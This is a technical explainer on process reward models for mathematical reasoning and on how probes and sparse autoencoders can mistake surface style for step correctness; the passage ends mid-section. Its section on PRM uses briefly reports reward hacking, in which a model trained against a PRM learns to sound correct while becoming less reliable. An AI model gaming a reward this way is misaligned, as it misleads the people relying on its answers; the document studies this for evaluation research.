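# Step correctness or surface features: what process reward models represent internally

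## What process reward models are and what it means to represent correctness

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written solution, usually to a mathematics problem. Developers build one by taking a large language model trained to predict text and retraining it to output scores. An outcome reward model instead gives one score to the whole response, which does not show where an error occurred. This matters because language models often reach right answers by faulty reasoning, and a single error can spoil an otherwise sound solution.

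*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, made PRMs prominent. The team had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions, trained a PRM on the labels, and used it to pick one solution per problem from a large pool. The solutions it picked were correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, a higher share than an outcome reward model or a majority vote achieved.

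Results like these show that the scores are useful, but not what determines them. Solutions differ in their mathematics and in surface features, such as wording, length and formatting, which can change while the mathematics stays the same. In real solutions, mathematical errors may well be correlated with surface features, so a PRM could perform well either by detecting errors or by detecting the kind of writing in which errors tend to occur.

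### From text to score

Take the problem "Pens cost £3 each. What do 12 pens cost?" and the step "12 × 3 = 36, so the total is £36." The PRM takes as input the problem, $x$, and the steps written so far, $s_1$ to $s_t$, and returns a score at the end of step $t$:

$$r_t = \mathrm{PRM}(x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

The score usually lies between 0 and 1. The PRM calculates it without using anything after step $t$. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this suits the use of PRMs during generation, when the later steps do not yet exist.

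The model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every vector from its previous value and the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector at one token and one layer is called a hidden state. The hidden state at the last token of a step can therefore hold information about the problem, the derivation so far, and how the text looks.

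The scoring head is the small final part of the PRM that turns the last hidden state into a score. In its simplest form it computes a weighted sum and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$r_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

Here $h_t$ is the last-layer hidden state at the end of step $t$, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is the squeezing function. Designs differ in detail. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, replace the part of the language model that predicts the next token with a head of two linear layers, trained at the last token of each step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, insert a special marker token after each step and apply a small network to the hidden state there. Li and colleagues keep the part that predicts the next token and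 compare how strongly it predicts "Yes" and "No". In all of these designs, any information that affects the score must be present in $h_t$, so researchers look for correctness in the hidden states.

During training, developers compare each score with a label $y_t$, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and adjust the network to reduce the cross-entropy:

$$-\left[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\right]$$

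Nothing in this expression mentions mathematics. Training strengthens any feature of the text that predicts the label.

Some PRMs, called generative PRMs, write a critique before they score. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes them as basing the reward on a chain of thought that the model has just produced. Their internals are harder to study than those of PRMs that score directly, because the critique is already part of the model's input when it outputs the score. A hidden state may encode the verdict only because the words "this product is wrong" appear a few tokens earlier.

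Developers use the scores in three main ways. They choose among finished solutions by combining each solution's step scores into one number, typically the product or the minimum, and keeping the solution that ranks highest. They guide a search by dropping partial solutions with low scores and extending the rest, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as pruning branches. They also use the scores as rewards when they train another model to solve problems. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that this training raised the accuracy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on grade-school word problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when an outcome reward model supplied the rewards.

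A PRM that scores style instead of correctness would do the most damage when used in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a PRM rewards plausible-looking steps, the model being trained may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Gadetsky and colleagues observed rapid reward hacking (the exploitation of flaws in a reward) when they trained a model against a PRM built on ground-truth step labels.

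### Two training targets

The label $y_t$ can stand for either of two quantities, and much confusion about PRMs comes from mixing them.

One is step correctness: whether a step is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, give the matching definition of an error, a step whose conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. The other is success probability, the chance that a solution continued from this step ends in the right answer:

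$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

Success probability became popular because it needs no human labellers. Wang and colleagues had a language model write eight continuations from each step and counted how many reached the known answer. The "soft" label is the fraction that succeed. The "hard" label, which they used for training, is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

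The two targets differ when a step is wrong but recoverable. Suppose the solution contains the step "12 × 3 = 38". Its step correctness is 0. If a quarter of a model's continuations from there correct the error and end with £36, the success probability is 0.25. The hard label will most likely be 1, since the chance that at least one of eight continuations recovers is $1 - 0.75^8$, or about 90%. On difficult problems, a correct step can get the hard label 0. If only 5% of continuations from a correct opening step succeed, this happens about two times in three, because $0.95^8$ is about 0.66.

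Researchers use the term PRM differently. Zhang and colleagues reserve it for models of step correctness and use "value model" for those that estimate the probability of success. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of PRM calibration, interprets PRM scores as estimates of that probability. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats both kinds as PRMs and notes that a logically correct step need not make a right answer more likely. It also lists two systems, BiRM and DuaShepherd, that have a separate output head for each target.

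The gap between the targets is large in practice. Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 samples twice, once by continuations and once by asking a large language model to check each step. The two methods agreed on the location of the error in only about 40% of samples. Some of that disagreement must come from mistakes by the checking model, so the figure overstates the difference between the targets. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It computed hard labels with two different models writing the continuations, and the labels matched on only 79% of steps. A step's success probability depends on which model continues from it, whereas a step such as 12 × 3 = 38 is wrong regardless of the model.

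If a PRM's target is success probability, some surface features are legitimate evidence, which complicates the study of its internals. A phrase such as "let me double-check that" doesn't change the mathematics of a step, but it may well raise the chance that the next step repairs an error. A PRM that gives a step a higher score because of the phrase could therefore be estimating its target accurately, even though the step is no more correct.

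Human labels also measure more than step correctness. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to accept a step only if it was correct, reasonable in context, and limited to computations that a reader can verify easily. Under these instructions, a true step that skipped too much work would be labelled negative. Training a PRM on these labels may therefore make its scores depend on how a step lays out its work as well as on whether the step is true.

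### Labels after the first error

In a continuation of the pen problem, the customer pays with a £50 note and wants to know the change. The solution has already wrongly put the total at £38, and its next step is "50 − 38 = 12, so the change is £12." The subtraction is right and the step follows from the previous one, but the change is actually £14, so whether the step counts as correct depends on a convention.

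Lightman and colleagues avoided the problem by ending the labelling at the first wrong step, and Zhang and colleagues deleted everything after it from their training data. A PRM trained this way gets no training signal for text that follows an error, so its scores there are extrapolations. Jia and colleagues label the whole solution up to a given point rather than individual steps. Once a solution contains an error, every longer version of it also counts as erroneous, so the £12 step would count as wrong because of the earlier error.

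That rule works for short solutions without self-correction. It fits poorly with reasoning traces, the long texts that reasoning models write before answering, which often include self-checks and corrections. In a trace, the step after an error might be "Wait, 12 × 3 is 36, so the change is £14." Yang and colleagues count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and as correct if it repairs the error or starts a sound new approach.

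Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, turn the same idea into arithmetic. For each step their PRM estimates a break probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step spoils a valid solution, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it mends a spoiled one. If $g_t$ is the probability that the solution contains no unresolved error after step $t$, then

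$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If $g = 0.1$ after the false total, and a correcting step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, the score rises back to about 0.9. Under Jia and colleagues' rule for solutions without self-correction, the score would have to stay low.

The choice of convention changes which scores count as mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested published PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with right final answers. The first set had no errors, and the second had errors that the solutions later corrected. The Math-Shepherd PRM classed 79% of the first set as correct but only 27% of the second. The PRM of Zhang and colleagues classed 98% and 88% as correct. Yang and colleagues interpret the drop as a weakness, which it is if a PRM should accept solutions that correct their own errors. If a PRM should flag any solution that ever contained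 an error, 27% is closer to the desired result. A researcher who looks for correctness in hidden states has to take labels from one of these conventions, and the findings hold only for that convention.

### One step in four versions

The earlier problem, the cost of 12 pens at £3 each, shows how correctness and style can vary independently. A solution can give the correct total, £36, or a wrong one, £38, and either can be written in plain or polished wording.

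| Version | Text of the step | Correctness detector | Style detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, right | 12 × 3 = 36. Total £36. | 1 | 0 |
| Polished, right | Multiplying the unit price of £3 by the quantity of 12 pens, we obtain a total cost of £36. | 1 | 1 |
| Plain, wrong | 12 × 3 = 38. Total £38. | 0 | 0 |
| Polished, wrong | Multiplying the unit price of £3 by the quantity of 12 pens, we obtain a total cost of £38. | 0 | 1 |

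A correctness detector changes its score when 36 becomes 38 and ignores the wording. A style detector that favours polish responds only to the wording. Both give the same scores to the polished right step and the plain wrong step, so a researcher needs the polished wrong step or the plain right step to tell them apart. If the right steps in a data set are mostly polished and the wrong steps mostly plain, style is a confound, meaning a property that varies with correctness and that a researcher can mistake for it.

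A real PRM may match neither column. A PRM trained on success probability would give both wrong versions scores above 0, and how far above would depend on how often continuations still reach the correct answer. A PRM may also mix the two signals, for instance by adding 0.3 for a right total and 0.7 for polished wording.

### Three claims about a PRM

The statement that a PRM "represents correctness" covers three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that one can read step correctness from its hidden states, that its score depends on that information, and that its scores locate errors.

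Consider a PRM whose hidden state consists of just two numbers, $c$ for correctness and $s$ for style, each 0 or 1 as in the table. Let the scoring head give $c$ a weight of 0 and $s$ a weight of 1. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier or regression fitted to hidden states, would recover $c$ perfectly, even though the score would equal $s$. This could easily happen in a real PRM, because its layers come from a language model that may have held information about correctness before anyone trained it to score. Gadetsky and colleagues rely on that possibility when they train a PRM on judgements about the first wrong step, which they extract from the word probabilities of an ordinary language model that had no training on step labels. Finding correctness in a PRM's hidden states may therefore reveal only what the original language model had learned, and not how the PRM computes its score.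 The same caution applies to features found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. To find out whether the score depends on the information, a researcher has to intervene by changing the hidden state and observing whether the score changes.

A score can depend on correctness and still fail to locate errors. Suppose the head computes $0.3c + 0.7s$. An intervention that flips $c$ always changes the score by 0.3, so the score depends on correctness. But the polished wrong step gets 0.7 and the plain right step gets 0.3, so treating the first score below 0.5 as an error would flag the right step and pass the wrong one. Training on success probability can also cause missed errors, because a PRM trained this way may respond strongly to correctness and still give 0.8 to a mistake that most continuations correct.

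Good error localization, the identification of the first wrong step in a solution, does not show what the score is based on. If every wrong step in a test set happened to be plainly written and every right step polished, a detector that responded only to style would find every error.

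## How linear probes and sparse autoencoders work, and how style can mislead them

Researchers mostly study a PRM's hidden states with linear probes and sparse autoencoders. Both tools find statistical patterns, so either can pick up a surface feature that correlates with correctness.

### Fitting a probe

A probe study of step correctness starts with steps that people or models have labelled right or wrong, and the labelling method can itself create patterns in the data. If labelling stops at the first error, as it did for Lightman and colleagues, a solution that goes wrong at its fifth step contributes four right steps and one wrong one. Right steps can then heavily outnumber wrong ones, and the wrong step in a faulty solution is always the last one labelled.

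Researchers run the PRM over each solution without changing its weights and save the hidden state at one token and one layer for every step. The token is usually the last one in the step, where the PRM produces its score. Researchers don't know the best layer in advance, so they often fit a separate probe at each one. They should choose the layer on data outside the final test set, because the best of 28 noisy results, one per layer, is usually partly due to luck.

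The probe has the same form as the simplest scoring head:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the saved hidden state and $p$ is the predicted probability that the step is right. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy between $p$ and the labels. The weights $w$ define a direction in hidden-state space, and $p$ rises as $h$ moves along it.

A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model, contains 4,096 numbers. A linear probe with that many inputs can almost always match every label in a set of 1,000 steps, even if the labels came from coin flips. Researchers therefore penalize large weights during fitting and judge the probe only on new data. Any preprocessing must also be fitted without the new data. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), for example, uses only the training data to determine how to scale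 the hidden states and compress them to fewer dimensions.

A fair test of a probe needs new problems as well as new steps. Suppose a data set has eight solutions to the pen problem and three of them contain "12 × 3 = 38". If a random split puts two of these steps in the training set and one in the test set, the probe can get the test step right because it memorized that 38 goes with "wrong" in this problem. Steps from a single solution also share most of their context, and if every step after an error counts as wrong, they often share a label too. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) kept all solutions to a problem on the same side of the split. *ROM* (2026), a study of overthinking in reasoning traces, grouped steps by response, which keeps each solution's steps together but can still leave two solutions to one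 problem on opposite sides.

### Predicting labels or predicting scores

Researchers can also train a probe to predict the PRM's own score instead of a correctness label. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) did this for Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. They recorded the PRM's scores for 12,000 steps from each language model whose solutions they studied. At each layer, they rescaled the activations to zero mean and unit variance and fitted a linear regression to five sixths of the data. They tested it on the rest using $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. An $R^2$ of 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average score.

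A probe for the score shows at which layer the score becomes predictable, but not whether the score has anything to do with correctness. A probe could predict a PRM's scores perfectly even if the PRM scored only polish. A probe for correctness labels may succeed by using information that the scoring head does not use, and only an intervention can reveal whether it does.

A probe trained to predict a PRM's scores is easy to mistake for one trained to predict the labels, because a good PRM's scores mostly agree with the labels. If they agree on 90% of steps, the two probes have the same target on those steps. Only the other 10%, where either the PRM or the label is wrong, can show which target a probe has learned.

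The scoring head of many PRMs is already a linear probe on the last layer. Lambert gives example code in which the head is one linear layer on the last hidden state. The PRM in *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for models that use external tools, has the same kind of head, and the software library *reward-lens* (2026) builds its methods for analysing reward models around it. Training such a PRM fits this probe and also adjusts all the layers below it to improve the probe's accuracy. A new probe fitted at the last layer on the same labels would have nearly the same weights, so its accuracy would add little to what the PRM's own accuracy already shows.

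A last-layer probe becomes informative if a researcher fits it to human labels in a PRM trained on success probability, uses steps with balanced styles, or probes the language model before its training as a PRM. The head can also be nonlinear. Zhang and colleagues built a head with two layers, which are equivalent to one unless a nonlinear function separates them. With such a function, the head can use information that a linear probe would miss.

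### Measuring how well a probe does

An accuracy of 80% sounds good, but if 70% of the test steps are right, a rule that calls every step right already scores 70%. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, a study of what reinforcement-learning agents encode about their tasks, expresses a probe's accuracy as a share of the possible improvement over this rule:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{maj}}{1 - \text{maj}}$$

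acc is the probe's accuracy, and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. With an acc of 0.80 and a maj of 0.70, recovery is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33, so the probe has closed a third of the gap between maj and perfect accuracy. Allchin also reports balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class. Always guessing "right" gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, no matter how common right steps are.

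Many studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step gets a higher $p$ than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of correct steps or on a cutoff for $p$.

A probe can still reach a high AUROC by recognizing hard problems. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of an AI agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives each attempt its task's overall failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90, although it cannot distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Testing on new problems doesn't solve this. If long geometry problems tend to produce errors,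 a probe can learn that and apply it to geometry problems it has never seen.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how much each kind of comparison contributes:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of right–wrong pairs in which both members come from the same problem, which is usually tiny in a large data set. In the data of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, more than 99.93% of pairs combined different tasks or different agents. A predictor that uses only the problem has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5, because it gives the same value to everything from that problem. Bulut closely reconstructed a published probe that predicts whether a final answer will be correct, and found a pooled AUROC of 0.849 but a within-problem AUROC of 0.496. A study of step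 correctness should therefore also compare right and wrong steps from the same problem.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Even with separate test data, a probe's accuracy may reflect what the probe has memorized more than what the hidden states make easy to read. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they built a control task by giving each distinct word a random tag and using that tag wherever the word appeared. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

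$$\text{selectivity} = \text{acc}_{\text{task}} - \text{acc}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% but left accuracy on parts of speech at 97.2%. The extra units improved accuracy almost entirely on the random tags, which is a good reason to prefer simple probes.

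*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the design of control tasks because the best model for one only memorizes, which makes the task unlike natural language. High control accuracy therefore shows only that a probe could have reached the real answers by memorizing.

In a control task for reasoning steps, the random label has to depend on something that recurs in the test data, such as the step's last token or its position. If every problem got its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of unseen problems, so control accuracy would be at chance however much the probe could memorize. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position, giving all hidden states at the same place in a chain of reasoning the same random label.

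The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the target property. A small calculation shows that this inference is too strong when a surface feature predicts the labels.

### When polish stands in for correctness

Suppose a researcher has 500 correct steps and 500 incorrect ones. Polished wording appears in 90% of the correct steps and 30% of the incorrect ones.

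| | Right steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 450 | 150 |
| Plain | 50 | 350 |

A probe that detects only polish labels every polished step right and every plain step wrong. It correctly classifies 450 right steps and 350 wrong steps, or 80% of the 1,000 steps. The majority rule is 50% accurate, so recovery is 0.60.

The probe's selectivity is also high. Random labels are unrelated to polish, so a probe that uses only polish scores about 50% on them. Its selectivity is then about 30 points, higher than the 26.0 of the linear probe for parts of speech. The probe uses a property that is present in the hidden states and predicts the labels. Control tasks with random labels don't detect this confound because they test for memorization, and the probe hasn't memorized anything.

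Balancing polish across right and wrong steps reveals that the probe relies on polish. The researcher can keep 150 right and 150 wrong polished steps, and 50 right and 50 wrong plain ones. The same probe now classifies 150 polished steps and 50 plain steps correctly out of 400, which is 50%. This balancing discards 600 of the original 1,000 steps.

Another way to expose the confound is to build it into the control task. The researcher shuffles the real labels among the polished steps and, separately, among the plain steps. Polish predicts the shuffled labels as well as it predicted the real ones, so the probe scores 80% on both and its selectivity is zero. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* controls for position in the same way, by shuffling labels among hidden states at the same place in the chain. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden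 state will succeed. Their AUROC was higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they must have used something besides position.

Hidden states can contain information about correctness even when a probe's accuracy falls to 50% on balanced data. Suppose that, besides polish, they contain a weak correctness signal that matches the label 70% of the time, independently of polish within each class. In the original data, a polished step with an unfavourable signal is still more likely to be right than wrong (135 steps to 105). A plain step with a favourable signal is still more likely to be wrong (105 steps to 35). The most accurate classifier would therefore ignore the signal and use only polish. It would score 80% on the original data and 50% on the balanced set, whereas a probe refitted on balanced data could reach 70%.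 To learn whether the information is present, a researcher has to balance the training data as well as the test data.

### Controls for surface features

The easiest control to run is a text-only baseline, a classifier that predicts the same labels from the text without any hidden states. A common version uses TF-IDF, which counts words or short phrases and gives more weight to the rarer ones. A more targeted version uses a list of suspected confounds, which in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) includes a step's length, how many numbers it contains, how closely it repeats earlier steps and the problem, and whether it uses filler phrases such as "let me think". The hidden states of a good language model encode most of these properties, so a probe is interesting only to the extent that it beats these baselines.

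The baseline needs as much care as the probe. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which probes safety classifiers, uses the same splits and calibration for TF-IDF features as for hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues found that a tree-based classifier did better than a linear one on the same eleven text features, so comparing the probe only with the linear classifier would have overstated the probe's advantage. They also decided in advance that a probe had to beat the best baseline by at least 0.05 AUROC. Their probe for final-answer correctness fell short, reaching 0.81 on two models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the text features. Adding the probe's output to the text features did improve the predictions, which suggests that the hidden states held a little extra information.

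Researchers can also remove the effect of a single known confound, such as length, from the hidden states. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* fits each number in the hidden state as a linear function of prompt length and keeps only the remainder. This does not remove nonlinear effects of length, such as when very short and very long prompts both tend to lead to errors.

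Text-only baselines cannot settle every case. A weak baseline may miss the surface feature that the probe uses. A strong one may do some of the mathematics itself, so a probe that performs equally well isn't necessarily reading style. A better control is to change the data so that style no longer predicts correctness. Researchers can balance the classes, as in the polish example, or build matched pairs with the same wording, length and layout, such as "12 × 3 = 36. Total £36." and "12 × 3 = 38. Total £38." But if the inserted errors are ones that no model would naturally make, the probe may detect that the text is unusual rather than false. Natural errors rewritten in several styles avoid this problem, provided that the rewriting doesn't change the mathematics.

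A third control is to train the probe on one style and test it on another. If all the training steps are plain, polish doesn't vary, so it can't help the probe fit the labels. If the probe also works on polished steps, that suggests it has found something common to both styles. Accuracy and AUROC can give different results in this test. Polish might shift every hidden state by the same amount along the probe's direction, so that all polished steps get a $p$ above 0.5. Accuracy would then fall to the level of always guessing "right", but AUROC among the polished steps would not change, because their order would stay the same.

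Test sets with misleading surface cues are harder still. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses 220 such queries to test probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. The probes got 79% right on the property each query targeted, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on words, phrases or sentence embeddings. That result rules out the cues those baselines could use, but any of these tests can miss a confound nobody thought of.

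### What a failed probe leaves open

A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent. Imagine that a hidden state contains one number for the total written in the step and another for the total the model computed. The step is right when the two are equal. A linear probe can subtract the computed total from the written one, which gives 0 for a right step, a negative number if the written total is too low, and a positive number if it is too high. Right steps therefore lie between the two kinds of wrong step, so no single cutoff can separate right from wrong. A small neural network could separate them, but Hewitt and Liang's results show that it could also memorize more than a linear probe.

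The researcher may also have chosen the wrong layer or token. A model may check a calculation only when it begins the next step, so the last token of the current step may be too early. For example, Subhnil and colleagues trained probes to find the step after which a solution could no longer recover, but no single probe beat a rule that guessed from the solution's length. For about half of the solutions, the hidden state they had stored for the final step came from an earlier step. Their labels were also noisy, because they estimated the chance of recovery from only 4 to 16 continuations. They conclude that the hidden states may still contain information about where recovery becomes impossible, and they suspect the noisy labels more than the misplaced tokens.

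### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what its labels describe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels, so it can turn up properties that the researcher had not thought to test. It consists of an encoder, which converts a hidden state $h$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $h$ from them. In a common form,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

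ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned weights. Each feature has a fixed direction in the decoder, and the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their activations. Training minimizes

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in the AUROC formula.

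The penalty favours descriptions with few active features. For example, a hidden state might consist of two numbers, (1, 1), and the dictionary might have three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Activating the first two directions at strength 1 rebuilds the hidden state at a penalty of $2\lambda$. Activating the third, diagonal direction at strength 1.41 rebuilds it equally well, apart from rounding, at a penalty of $1.41\lambda$, so training favours the single feature. If (1, 1) recurs across many texts, the diagonal feature may correspond to something a person can recognize.

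Some SAEs directly limit the number of active features. Dontsov and colleagues trained one SAE for each of the PRM's 28 layers, each with 32,768 features, and kept only the strongest activations in each batch, which left about 60 features active per token. Their SAEs accounted for 72% to 92% of the variation in the hidden states, depending on the layer. The part that an SAE fails to reconstruct could contain information about correctness, so a PRM may represent correctness even if its SAEs have no feature for it.

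Nothing in the loss favours mathematics over style. If line breaks or polished phrases account for much of the variation in the hidden states, training will produce features for them. The researcher then has to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the tokens that activate it most. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, describe one feature that responds to symbolic mathematics, with top tokens such as "matrix", "rows" and "theta". Another responds to words such as "think", "formula" and "remember", but also to common function words. They call their interpretation of this second feature suggestive.

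### Choosing features and then testing them

To find features related to correctness, a researcher compares how active each feature is in two groups of text and keeps the features whose activity differs most. Reporting how well those features separate the same two groups is circular, because the researcher chose them for doing so.

Features that are pure noise can appear to separate right steps from wrong ones. Suppose 1,000 right steps and 1,000 wrong steps each have 16,384 features that are independent, normally distributed random numbers. By chance, about 819 of the features will differ between the two groups at the 5% significance level. Adding these up, with the sign reversed for those that are higher in wrong steps, gives a score that classifies about 93% of the 2,000 steps correctly, but it would be right only half the time on new steps.

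Nagilla and colleagues, working with groups and a dictionary of this size, trained an SAE on solutions with high and low rewards. They measured how well its features separated the two groups using the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they form distinct clusters. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. When they kept only the features that distinguished the groups and compressed them into a low-dimensional map, it rose to 0.79. They attribute the increase to the selection and do not treat it as evidence that the SAE separates good reasoning from bad. However, selection alone did not produce the 0.79. In an SAE trained on ordinary text, no feature passed their selection threshold, and the 50 features that differed most between the groups gave a score of only 0.02. The first SAE had also been trained on the same curated solutions used to measure the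 separation.

The remedy is to choose features on one set of problems and measure them on another. Dontsov and colleagues partly did this when they looked for features that are more active in the output of reasoning models than in that of other models. They scored each feature by dividing its average activity in reasoning-model text by the sum of its averages in both kinds of text. They wanted scores above 0.7, which means the feature is more than 2.3 times as active in reasoning-model text. They compared the two kinds of text in 108 pairings of models and data sets, choosing features on 72 and checking them on the other 36. But the 108 pairings combine only three reasoning models, four other models and three data sets, so the two groups of pairings overlap heavily in their sources. Testing on a model not used in the selection would be a stricter check.

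Testing SAE features on separate data removes the circularity but not the confound. In the polish example, a feature for polished wording would be three times as active in correct steps as in wrong ones, and it would pass the same test on any new data where correct steps are more often polished. SAE features therefore need the same text-only baselines and balanced data as probes do. Nagilla and colleagues found that a TF-IDF classifier using only the text separated high-reward from low-reward solutions with an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out data.

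## Correctness probes in ordinary language models

A PRM begins as an ordinary language model, so its hidden states may encode correctness before anyone trains it to score steps. Several studies have predicted correctness from the hidden states of ordinary models with good accuracy. Others have found that much of that accuracy often comes from the form of the solution or the difficulty of the problem.

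### Whole solutions

In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve competition problems from the MATH dataset. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a solution to get one vector. They compressed this vector to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and fitted a linear classifier to predict whether the solution was correct. In cross-validation on 3,000 instances, accuracy was about 80% at every layer.

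The labels apply to whole solutions, which count as correct if they reach the reference answer, so the result doesn't show whether the error in a wrong solution can be located from the hidden states. The 80% accuracy also needs a baseline. In the paper's later experiments, the same model solved 47.2% of the MATH test problems in a single attempt. If a similar share of the 3,000 instances were correct, always guessing "wrong" would score about 53%, and the classifier would have closed a little under 60% of the gap between that and perfect accuracy.

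The flat profile across layers is a reason for caution. To detect that "12 × 3 = 38" is false, a model has to multiply 12 by 3 and compare the result with 38. This probably takes several layers, so a probe for correctness should do worse at the earliest layers than in the middle of the network. Surface features, however, are already available at the first layer, whose input is a fixed vector for each token. The average of these vectors depends only on how often each token occurs, so it is a compressed version of the word counts that a TF-IDF classifier uses.

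The average even carries information about length. If every solution contains exactly one command to box the final answer, that command's vector makes up 1/200 of the average in a 200-token solution and 1/1,000 in a 1,000-token one. Counts of individual words also reveal the topic, which gives some indication of how hard the problem is.

The flat profile doesn't prove that the classifier relied on such cues. Later layers usually retain much of what earlier layers encode, so a surface cue can remain readable throughout the network while later layers add real information about correctness. The profile could still be flat if the cue and the added information correctly classify mostly the same solutions. A classifier fitted only to word counts from the same 3,000 instances would show how much of the 80% those counts can explain.

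Guo and colleagues also built a reward model, SWIFT, from these hidden states, and its results are harder to attribute to the problem. For each token, SWIFT computes a reward $r_t$ and a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1 from the hidden states at all layers, using only linear functions and a squeezing function for the weight. The score of a solution is the weighted average

$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

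When SWIFT picked one of 64 solutions to each MATH problem, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 47.2% to 62.6%. The best of the other reward models reached 53.4%, and the Math-Shepherd PRM reached 49.0%. All 64 candidates answer the same problem, so recognizing hard problems can't help with the choice, but if some of the solutions stop before they give an answer, a reward model gains accuracy just by avoiding them.

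SWIFT also had the advantage of training on the same model's solutions, eight for each of 6,000 problems. That alone probably doesn't explain the result, because a much larger reward model that reads text reached only 50.2% after similar training.

### Single steps

PRMs score steps, so probes for single steps are more relevant than probes for whole solutions. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe on a frozen language model, whose weights they left unchanged. They used a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, with fewer than 10 million parameters, instead of a linear probe. It processes the hidden states of all the tokens in a step, averages the results and outputs the probability that the step is correct.

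The training data were about 32,000 solutions to problems from the set that Lightman and colleagues used. A language model with access to the reference answer labelled each step. One version used DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, for the labelling, and the other used the same model that had written the solutions.

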